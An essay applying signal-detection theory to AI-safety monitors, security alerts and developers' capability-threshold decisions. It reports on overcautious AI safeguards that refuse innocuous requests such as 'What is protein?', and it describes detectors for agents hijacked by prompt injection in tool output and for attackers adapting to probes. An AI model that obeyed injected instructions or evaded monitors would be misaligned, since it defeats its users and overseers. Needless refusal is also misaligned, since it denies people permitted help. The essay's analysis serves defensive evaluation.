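Suppose one detector scores every dangerous conversation above 99% of safe ones, but the remaining 1% of safe conversations score higher still. Its AUROC is 0.99. A second detector scores 60% of dangerous conversations above every safe one but can't distinguish the other 40% from safe conversations, so its AUROC is 0.80. With 100 dangerous conversations in a million and L at 100, the first detector at its best cut-off catches all 100 but raises 9,999 false alarms. Measured in false alarms, the company's net gain is 1. The second detector catches 60 with no false alarms, for a net gain of 6,000.

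Privacy researchers have met the same problem. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) cites work by Carlini and colleagues on attacks that try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Some of these attacks have good average accuracy but fail to identify any records at realistic thresholds.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar failure in a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. The probe was used to predict whether an AI agent would obey instructions that an attacker had planted in its data. It had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a cut-off intended to give a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. The true hit rate could be as high as about 8%, and 38 cases is below the minimum of 40 that Gao had planned to require before drawing conclusions.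 Two related detectors, with cut-offs intended to give a 10% false-alarm rate, had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test set.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

Benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of dangerous cases than real use does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or malfunctioning agents. In the test sets that mixed good and bad cases, the share of bad cases ranged from 16% to 86%, and none of the evaluations varied its own share.

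Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic records of agents using tools such as email and banking. In the dangerous records, text returned by a tool contains an attacker's instructions and the agent follows them. One detector, a simple statistical model of which tools the agent called and how it behaved, had an AUROC of 0.879. They set its cut-off to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On the test set, it caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of safe records.

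Half the test records were attacks, and about 80% of the alarms were correct. If 2% of records were attacks, the same error rates would mean that 7.6% of alarms were correct, or about 12 false alarms for each correct one. At the screening company's base rate of 1 in 10,000, there would be about 2,500 false alarms for each correct one.

The result also depends on which safe cases the test includes. About a quarter of the safe records were "hard negatives", safe cases that resemble dangerous ones, and the detector flagged these more than three times as often as ordinary records. The table assumes that 2% of records are attacks:

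| Safe records in the test | False-alarm rate | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.8% | 11.7% | 7.5 |
| The benchmark's mix | 19.2% | 7.6% | 12.2 |
| Hard only | 38.7% | 3.9% | 24.6 |

Someone who sees only the alarms should act on them if L exceeds the number in the last column. If L is 20, acting is worthwhile when all the safe records in use are ordinary, but not when they are all hard.

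A second detector, a small neural network that read the sequence of tool calls, had an AUROC of 0.936. That is only 0.057 higher than the first detector's, but at a 2% attack rate its precision would be 24%, three times the first detector's. It caught fewer attacks, 68% instead of 77%.

A third detector learned from the full text of the records and reached an AUROC of 0.999 with no false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues tried it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded runs by real models, its AUROC fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing, and no other detector trained on AgentDrift beat chance there either. The text detector had apparently learned patterns produced by the way AgentDrift's data was generated. For example, the string "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary safe records used for training and in under 5% of the attacked ones.

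AlignmentCheck, a released monitor trained on neither AgentDojo nor AgentDrift, did generalize. It uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. With an open-weight Llama model, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, but its standard decision rule would have a precision of only 9.6% at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, that precision would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

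A cut-off can also fail when the tools are unfamiliar. When Abbasi and colleagues left one domain, such as banking, out of the training data and tested on it, the first detector's false-alarm rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%.

### The weights behind the Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's cut-off by minimising a weighted average of its error rates, with these weights:

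- 5 for misses
- 2 for false alarms on hard cases, such as a student's question about a past security breach
- 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts

The validation set contained only short attacks and short ordinary prompts, so the weight of 2 did not affect the cut-off. It affected only the comparison of finished detectors on the test set.

Weights of 50 and 5 may look like a judgement that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. But they apply to error rates, not to individual errors, so the weight on false alarms divided by the weight on misses is β, which here is 10. Solving β = (1−π)/(πL) for L gives the cost ratio that would justify the weights:

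| Share of prompts that are attacks | Implied L |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 |

The weights imply that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss only if half of all prompts are attacks. If 1 in 10,000 are, they imply that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues give the rarity of attacks as one reason for the weights (they write that "true negatives" are very rare, but evidently mean attacks). The low weight on hard prompts has a similar explanation. Weights of 2 for hard prompts and 50 for ordinary ones would be right if all false alarms were equally bad and hard prompts were 25 times rarer.

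Their first version used a weight of 1 for misses, which makes β 50. An appendix reports that this reduced false alarms but led to extremely high miss rates, so they changed the weight to 5. These are the test results for the type of probe they selected for further experiments:

| | Weight of 1 for misses | Weight of 5 for misses |
|---|---|---|
| Implied L if 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack | 200 | 1,000 |
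| False alarms on short ordinary prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on short hard prompts | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Misses on short attacks | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Misses on attacks spread over several messages | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Misses on attacks rewritten by an AI | 69.6% | 42.5% |

On short prompts, the change raised the hit rate by 8.1 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by about 0.5, a slope of roughly 17. That is worthwhile when β is 10 but not when it is 50, as the theory predicts. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it is worthwhile if L is above about 600. (The comparison is approximate, because the weights also determined which of 100 training runs they kept.)

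Kramár and colleagues therefore chose the weight of 5 by deciding which error rates were tolerable, without estimating a base rate or the cost of an attack. They did not endorse the implied L of 1,000.

Cut-offs chosen on short prompts did not always work on long ones. One older type of probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks embedded in long prompts. Another design flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts. The selected probe missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long ordinary prompts.

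The team also tried using two cut-offs and sending prompts that scored between them to the Gemini 2.5 Flash language model for a second opinion. Deferring about 8% of prompts this way gave a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the uncertainty was large.

### Why to count false alarms per session

AI agents work in sessions that can run to hundreds of thousands of words, and a detector may check every step. If it has a 5% false-alarm rate per step and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps is

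1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

Gao points out that more data on single steps can't correct this, because the test measures the error rate per step rather than per session. If errors are independent, the rate per step would have to be about 0.5% to keep the rate for a ten-step session at 5%. If they are not independent, a 5% rate per step could mean anything from 5% to 50% per ten-step session.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for Beam, a language model made by Reflection AI, to detect both harmful requests and harmful help from the model. They set their cut-offs by the share of safe sessions flagged, because a single false alarm can interrupt a harmless session. Their data consisted of about 65,000 conversations, roughly half from deployment and the rest from outside vendors and an AI system that tried to provoke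 misuse. Another AI system divided each conversation into passages and labelled them.

The test set had 2,828 sessions with at least one harmful passage and 3,454 without. The table compares the probe with three general-purpose language models that read the text, using cut-offs meant to flag at most 1% or 5% of safe sessions:

| Detector | Hit rate, 1% setting | Actual false-alarm rate | Hit rate, 5% setting | Actual false-alarm rate |
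|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 80.2% | 0.98% | 94.1% | 5.44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 73.3% | 1.33% | 90.7% | 5.27% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.9% | 1.22% | 92.6% | 5.85% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 40.1% | 0.46% | 85.8% | 4.75% |

The probe's lead was larger for individual passages. At the 5% setting it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. One correct alarm is enough to catch a session, so a detector can miss many passages and still have a high hit rate per session. The missed passages matter if the developer wants to stop each harmful action as it happens.

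False alarms accumulated as Gao describes. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.8% of passages in wholly safe sessions, but 5.4% of those sessions contained at least one flagged passage.

Moving the probe from the 1% setting to the 5% setting raises the hit rate by 13.9 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 4.46, or 3.1 points of hit rate per point of false-alarm rate. If one session in 10,000 is dangerous, the looser setting is better only if a miss is more than about 3,200 times as bad as a false alarm (L > 3,200).

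But the safe sessions in this test were unusually difficult. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged only 0.09% at the stricter setting and 0.56% at the looser one. With those false-alarm rates and the same hit rates, the looser setting would be better whenever L exceeded about 340. The choice of safe sessions therefore changes the break-even cost ratio nearly tenfold.

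Alfano and colleagues also tested detectors on single requests about cybersecurity. The probe had the highest AUROC, 0.962, compared with 0.957 for GLM-5.3 Flash, but GLM did better at low false-alarm rates. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 68% of harmful requests and flagged 15 of 750 safe ones, while GLM caught 62% and flagged two. The likelihood ratio of an alarm was therefore about 34 for the probe and about 230 for GLM, although the second figure is imprecise because it is based on only two false alarms.

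### Theoretical and fitted thresholds

If a detector's probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match actual frequencies, a company can set the threshold at 1/(1 + L) without fitting it to labelled cases. It still needs labelled cases to check the calibration.

Brom and Weigang compared theoretical and fitted thresholds on a harmless task, working out what someone wants from a voice assistant. A program either acted on its most probable answer or sent the request to a person for review. If a wrong action is ten times as bad as a review, the program should act only when its confidence is above 90%. For Jev, whose probabilities were fairly well calibrated, this theoretical threshold gave a loss equivalent to 0.248 reviews per request, close to the 0.234 for a threshold fitted to 1,000 labelled requests.

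For Laya, an open-weight program with overconfident probabilities, the theoretical threshold gave a cost of 0.99. Brom and Weigang then applied temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number to make all of a program's probabilities more or less extreme, and the cost fell to 0.79. When a wrong action was counted as being as bad as 100 reviews, the same correction made a larger difference, reducing the cost from 3.04 to 1.28.

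Fitted thresholds can be unreliable at extreme cost ratios because very few errors occur near them. One test used a version of Laya given extra training on the task, with a wrong action counted as 100 times as costly as a review. On new data, the fitted threshold had a cost of 0.90 per request, compared with 0.59 for the theoretical one, because the fitted threshold depended on a handful of errors in the validation set. Temperature scaling doesn't always help either, since one adjustment may improve probabilities on average but worsen them near 99%. It raised the cost for another version of Laya from 0.83 to 1.01, though that difference came from only four additional errors.

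Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, found that neither approach was reliable on six datasets, four of them about moderation or safety. They set a limit on the share of dangerous cases among those a detector passes, and compared three ways of choosing the threshold:

| Method | Settings in which the limit was exceeded | Average excess, in percentage points |
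|---|---|---|
| Theoretical threshold | 42.0% | 7.09 |
| Fitted to validation data | 51.7% | 1.17 |
| Fitted with a statistical safety margin | 7.8% | 0.10 |

The fitted thresholds failed slightly more often, but the theoretical ones failed by a much wider margin when a detector was badly calibrated. Jev's stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points on one moderation dataset and 18 on another. The third method often found no threshold it could certify. With a limit of 5%, it certified one for only 10 of 47 combinations of detector and dataset.

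These limits suit datasets in which about half the cases are dangerous. If one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, the screening company could meet a limit of 5% by passing every conversation. The method would require detection only if the limit were well below 0.01%.

### Staged attacks and too few safe cases

Most dangerous cases in benchmarks are staged, and staged cases can be easier to recognise. At the 1% setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 92% of dangerous sessions from their automated attack campaign but only 73% of those from deployment. It also flagged safe deployment sessions about six times as often as safe sessions from the campaign. Alfano and colleagues excluded passages that their labelling system could not clearly label, which probably made the test easier because detectors are most likely to get ambiguous passages wrong.

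A test also gives little evidence about attacks unlike those in it. When Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks by an outside firm's AI attacker, the share of attempts that succeeded and went unflagged fell from 8.3% to 0.6%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would work against an attacker who adapts to it. Even without that feedback, at least one attack succeeded unflagged for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour.

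Very small false-alarm rates require many safe cases. GLM-5.3 Flash flagged none of the 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.12%. In a million safe sessions, that would mean 1,200 false alarms. Gao gives the minimum number of independent safe cases needed to certify a threshold with 95% confidence as

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − maximum false-alarm rate).

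| Maximum false-alarm rate | Safe cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

With only the minimum number of safe cases, the cut-off has to be at the highest score among them, which may miss many dangerous cases. The safe cases must also be independent, so ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten cases. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent safe cases, too few even for a false-alarm limit of 10%, and Gao set no threshold.

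The screening company could get 30,000 conversations from a few minutes of traffic. Since only about three of them would be dangerous, it could measure the false-alarm rate by having employees read just the flagged conversations and count how many were safe. Measuring the miss rate is much harder, because the missed conversations are among the unflagged ones.

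## Alarm systems in use and what their records show

Organisations that screen many real cases can count their alarms and check which were correct. Computer security teams have done this for longer than AI companies.

### One security centre's 115 million alerts

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for intruders. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examines the alerts received by one such team at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The team received an average of 134,000 alerts a day from April 2018 to August 2020, and 24,000 a day from December 2020 to July 2022. In the later period, only 1,114 of 14.4 million alerts, or about 0.01%, belonged to successful attacks.

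A single incident produced 1,101 of those 1,114 alerts. In November 2021 an intruder took over a badly configured database server and used it to attack other machines. Each of the server's 1,069 login attempts triggered an alert. Without that incident, only about one alert in 1.1 million would have belonged to a successful attack.

The 0.01% is the precision of the alerts, and it depends on what counts as an attack:

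| Reason for the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 23.72% |

If failed attacks count too, precision is at least 27%, more than 3,000 times higher. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly detects what it was designed to detect but has a harmless explanation. For example, security firms the centre had hired to test its defences set off 2.7 million alerts. A more accurate detector of network scans would still flag these tests, because the scans are real and only the centre's staff know who ordered them. In interviews for Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic's *99% False Positives*, security staff attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers.

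An automatic system handled 45% of the alerts in the later period, which left 13,764 a day for a team of nine. At one minute per alert, reviewing them would have taken each member more than 25 hours a day.

### Exclusions that nobody removes

A team that gets too many false alarms can exclude particular cases from a detection rule. For example, a rule meant to detect programs stealing passwords from a computer's memory may also flag antivirus software, so an analyst adds an exclusion for that software.

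Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced such changes through nine years of SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules. They compared successive versions of each rule and counted an exclusion as added when the rule's list of exceptions grew but its coverage did not. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 86% ended with more than they started with. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

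Dhananjeyan and U suggest that people review a rule when it raises an alert, and that an exclusion removes the alerts that would prompt a review. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that maintainers were no quicker to remove exclusions when a rule was the only one covering an attack technique, although their data included only 71 such exclusions.

An exclusion is justified if the evidence it ignores has a likelihood ratio below β. This may be true when an analyst adds the exclusion but no longer true once attackers learn about it. Of the exclusions based on file names or locations, 64% would apply to any program whose author chose a suitable file name. The rules are public, so attackers can look these names up. However, the study did not observe any attacks, and organisations that use the rules may add or remove exclusions. Dhananjeyan and U recommend giving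 each exclusion an expiry date, so that someone has to decide whether to keep it.

### One detector at two false-alarm rates

PyPI is the main public repository of Python packages, the ready-made code that programmers install. It introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) built a detector that could run at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for PyPI and 10% for a company checking the packages it uses.

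Over 37 days, they ran it on about 92,000 new PyPI releases, of which 216 were malicious. The last column of the table shows how many extra false alarms come with each additional correct alarm, compared with the row above. Loosening the threshold to a row's setting is worthwhile only if L exceeds the number in that column.

| False-alarm setting | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | Extra false alarms per extra correct one |
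|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 69% | |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53% | 3 |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 19% | 8 |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.1% | 523 |
| 30% | 208 | 27,478 | 0.8% | 1,527 |

The 0.1% setting misses 124 of the 216 malicious releases. It is the best of these settings only if L is between about 3 and 8. Installing malware is surely more than eight times as bad as spending a minute on a false alarm, but PyPI's maintainers have only about 20 minutes a week for this work. At a minute per alarm, the 1% setting would take them three hours a week. Montaruli and colleagues estimated that the 0.1% setting would take 15 minutes a week, but they counted only false alarms. Checking the correct alarms too would bring the total to 33 minutes.

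The company used 1,596 releases in the same period. At the 10% setting, the detector raised 46 false alarms, just over one a day. That is an actual false-alarm rate of 2.9%, so these packages evidently looked less suspicious than PyPI's as a whole. None of the releases was malicious, so the trial could not measure the hit rate.

The number of packages screened determines whether reviewers can keep up, although it does not appear in the formula for β. The company can use a looser threshold because it has few packages to check and staff to check them.

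### Fixed thresholds in medicine and aviation

Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests from the 1980s whose manufacturers had set the thresholds for screening donated blood. The thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If a false alarm and a missed infection were equally bad, the optimal β would be over 3,000 for the donors and about 1 for the clinic visitors.

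One of the tests had a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 17% at a threshold where the slope of its ROC curve was 0.40. Its precision would be 0.2% among the donors and 82% among the clinic visitors. Given that slope, the threshold is optimal for donors if a miss is about 8,300 times as bad as a false alarm, and for clinic visitors if a miss is 3 times as bad. The first ratio may be reasonable, since a false alarm wastes a pint of blood and a miss can infect a patient. But Swets and colleagues found no published reasoning for any of the thresholds.

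In aviation, people who did the same job used very different thresholds. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with electrical eddy currents. Their false-alarm rates ran from zero to almost 100%. Average AUROC also varied between bases, from about 0.55 to 0.95, so some technicians needed better training as well as a common threshold.

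Buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate and did not mention false alarms. By one estimate, a proposed detector of explosives in luggage, with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, would give 5 million false alarms for each correct one. That implies that about one bag in 95 million contains a bomb. Commercial weather forecasters, by contrast, had been using the optimal formula to set thresholds since the 1970s.

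Detectors in most fields are also less accurate than those numbers suggest. Scurich, John and Burns, in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, reproduce values of d′ that Arkes and Mellers collected in 2002:

| Task | d′ |
|---|---|
| Predicting job success in the Navy | 0.6–0.8 |
| Eyewitness identification of faces | 0.8 |
| Forecasting tornadoes | 1.0 |
| Forecasting rain in Chicago | 1.5 |
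| Testing for cervical cancer | 1.6–1.8 |
| Blood test for prostate cancer | 2.0 |
| Lie detection by polygraph | 1.5–2.7 |

Values of d′ between 1 and 2 are typical, and researchers rarely report 3 or more. The package detector's error rates on PyPI imply a d′ between 2.3 and 3.4, depending on the setting, so it did unusually well. The screening company's detector, at 3.6, would be exceptional. With L at 1,000, at its best cut-off it catches 88 of the day's 100 dangerous conversations and flags about 7,300 safe ones. A detector with a d′ of 2 would catch 44 and flag about 15,700 at its best cut-off.

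### What AI companies have published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics cites OpenAI's chief executive as saying that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimates correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

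About 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with 0.01% of messages. A threshold for flagging messages therefore needs a different base rate from one for flagging users.

OpenAI based the estimates on an initial analysis of real traffic and warned that small differences in measurement could change them significantly. The reason is that a detector flags some safe messages too:

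share flagged = π × hit rate + (1−π) × false-alarm rate.

Solving for the base rate gives

π = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

Suppose a detector with a hit rate of 80% flags 0.03% of messages. The base rate is 0.0125% if the detector's false-alarm rate is 0.02%, but half that if the false-alarm rate is 0.025%. OpenAI's announcement did not include the error rates needed to calculate the base rate this way.

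In 2025 Anthropic introduced constitutional classifiers, which are detectors meant to stop jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Anthropic reported that they reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. On real traffic from its free and Pro users, refusals were 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference too small to be statistically significant in that sample.

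But *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives this refusal rate as one reason the system was hard to deploy. Across a million requests, it would add 3,800 refusals. If one request in 10,000 was dangerous, at least 97% of those refusals would be false alarms. The newer version uses a form of deferral, in which a probe that needs little compute checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic says this version's refusal rate is much lower.

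Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had stricter safeguards. When they flag a request, a less capable model usually answers it instead. A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would if the request were refused, which raises L and justifies a lower threshold. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the safeguards as "intentionally broad". According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" triggered one at launch.

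Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes the company's statement that the safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Fortune (2026) reports its estimate for a separate restriction on help with developing AI. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a large reduction in interventions on biology questions. These figures differ in what they count and where they come from:

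| Measure | Figure | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Extra refusals, first classifiers | 0.38 percentage points | Real traffic from free and Pro users |
| Fable 5 sessions that triggered a safeguard | Under 5% | Company's average at launch |
| Traffic affected by limits on AI development | 0.03% | Company's estimate at launch |
| Drop in biology requests sent to a weaker model | About 85% | Company's own testing |

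These figures include correct alarms as well as false ones, so none of them is a false-alarm rate. If every biology intervention that disappeared had been a false alarm, the precision of the remaining interventions would be 6.7 times as high as before. The 85% figure alone doesn't show whether the safeguards now also miss more dangerous requests.

### Unchecked cases, adapting attackers and changing base rates

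Staff usually investigate only the cases that triggered an alarm, so they rarely learn about misses. At the supercomputing centre, network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Users reported two of those four, and the centre discovered the other two by other means. Any attack that nobody noticed is missing from the count, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the unexplained alerts may come from such attacks.

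The screening company's detector misses ten dangerous conversations a day among the 990,000 or so that it doesn't flag. If employees checked unflagged conversations at random, they would have to read roughly 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one of the ten. They could instead start with the 10,000 conversations just below the cut-off, which contain about four of the misses if scores are normally distributed. To estimate the total, the company would also need a random sample of lower-scoring conversations, giving more weight to those that were less likely to be chosen. Only that sample could find a well-disguised dangerous conversation, because it would score far below the cut-off.

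Attackers also change their behaviour in response to a detector. An earlier study found that 69% of malicious packages had their harmful code in the installation file. Montaruli and colleagues found it there in only 38% of the malicious packages they detected, and suggest that attackers may be avoiding a file that security tools watch closely. The US Transportation Security Administration allows for such reactions by choosing passengers for quicker screening partly at random. A safer score makes selection more likely but not certain, so a terrorist can't rely on getting quicker screening. If nobody reacted to the rule, this randomness would only add errors.

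Anthropic charges for some refused requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does this for biology and two other categories, where it says false alarms are least common. At launch, Fable 5 gave weaker answers to some requests about AI development without telling the user, but Anthropic made these interventions visible after criticism. Hidden interventions give an attacker less to learn from, but they prevent harmless users from reporting false alarms.

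The number of alarms can be a poor guide to changes in the base rate. If dangerous conversations became twice as common, the screening company's daily alarms would rise by less than 1%, from 10,089 to 10,178. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1% would add about 1,000 alarms even if dangerous conversations became no more common. To notice the doubling, the company would have to check what share of its alarms were correct, which would rise from 0.9% to 1.8%.

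The cases a detector has to judge also change. With its false-alarm rate set at 1%, an earlier version of the package detector caught about 95% of malicious packages in a benchmark but only 69% of those arriving on PyPI. Adding 80 days of PyPI releases to the training data raised the hit rate on later releases from 71% to 83%.

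## Decisions by AI developers that a danger threshold was or was not met

When a developer classifies one new model, or a reviewer decides about one user, there is no frequency of outcomes to check the decision against. Researchers can examine the evidence the company cited, the standard it stated and the action it took, and then work out which ratios of error costs would justify that action.

Acting at a probability of danger p minimises expected cost only if L is at least (1−p)/p. Declining to act at the same probability does so only if L is at most (1−p)/p. A single decision therefore sets a limit on L but doesn't determine its value:

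| Probability of danger | Acting implies L is at least | Not acting implies L is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 999 |
| 1% | 99 | 99 |
| 5% | 19 | 19 |
| 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the decisions below, the companies gave reasons but no probabilities, so any implied ratio depends on an assumed p.

### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections stricter than those for any of its earlier models. The protections are meant to prevent the model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to prevent attackers from stealing the model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them.

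The evidence was a rise in test scores. Anthropic later explained that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop such weapons. It had not found that the model could do so, but its policy at the time, as Anthropic described it, required the stricter protections if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one.

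Anthropic's "cannot rule out" standard doesn't specify a probability. If Anthropic would have considered the danger ruled out at any probability below 5%, the standard implies an L of 19. If it required a probability below 1%, L is 99. A developer with a 10% prior would need a clean test result with a likelihood ratio of about 0.09 to reach 1%, and tests for rare harms seldom provide evidence that strong. A developer that read the standard strictly would end up applying protections to almost every capable model.

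That may be acceptable if needless protection does little harm. Anthropic expected its new classifiers to add moderate computing costs and occasionally block legitimate questions. The security measures were more extensive, with over 100 controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. This makes a false alarm less harmful, whereas no one can undo the theft of a model.

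The company also chose not to withhold the model, and that choice has a different L. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards cost 10 and prevent 90% of the harm:

| | Cost if the model is dangerous | Cost if it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 10,000 | 0 |
| Release with safeguards | 1,010 | 10 |
| Withhold | 200 | 200 |

L is 899 for adding safeguards and about 4.3 for withholding a model that would otherwise be released with them. Releasing with safeguards is therefore best at any probability of danger between 0.11% and 19%. Two people whose estimates of that probability differ by more than a hundredfold could both support Anthropic's decision to release with safeguards.

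### OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this but would treat it as High as a precaution.

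The classification activated safeguards. The model would refuse requests that might help someone produce a biological weapon, and other systems would flag suspicious requests for expert review. A member of OpenAI's staff, quoted by Fortune (2025), couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to do severe harm, but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive mitigations.

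This wording is compatible with a wider range of probabilities than Anthropic's. Someone who lacks definitive evidence might put the danger at 2% or at 80%. Acting at 2% implies that L is at least 49, but acting at 80% implies only that L is at least 0.25, which does not show much caution. The wording does show that OpenAI rejected the standard of waiting until it was 95% sure, which would have treated needless safeguards as 19 times as bad as missing safeguards on a dangerous model.

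The two companies' rules also differ on precaution. Anthropic's policy required protections when the company was unsure. OpenAI's stated threshold was a capability, and the company chose to act without having shown that the model had it. An outsider could predict from Anthropic's rule that an uncertain case would get protections, but would have to rely on OpenAI's discretion for the same result. OpenAI made the same choice again when it gave gpt-5-thinking the same classification for the same reason.

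Test scores may not explain why the classification began with ChatGPT agent. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* found that the model performed similarly to earlier ones such as o3. A developer can reasonably reach a different decision on similar scores if new tools make the model more useful to an attacker, or if safeguards have become cheaper. The developer may also have become more cautious, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

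### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic amended its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. The amended filing stated that the company had met a threshold for AI-accelerated progress set out in its safety policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and how fast it was progressing overall, not on anything it had seen in current models.

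The policy allows this because Anthropic meets the threshold if it will "observe or expect" a doubling of its pace of progress, defined as two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. A model that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerned the pace of research across the whole company.

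METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published its own estimate five days earlier, after eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

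If one treats the confidence interval as a rough statement of belief, the chance that the true factor was already above 2 is about 40%. Acting on that chance alone would imply an L of at least 1.5. The chance of a doubling soon is higher, since METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The main argument for acting on expectations is that by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind those scores is over. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

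The argument against relying on an unpublished forecast is that outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Zinner, the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models, and the filing did not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Without that information, outsiders can't estimate the probability p on which the company acted.

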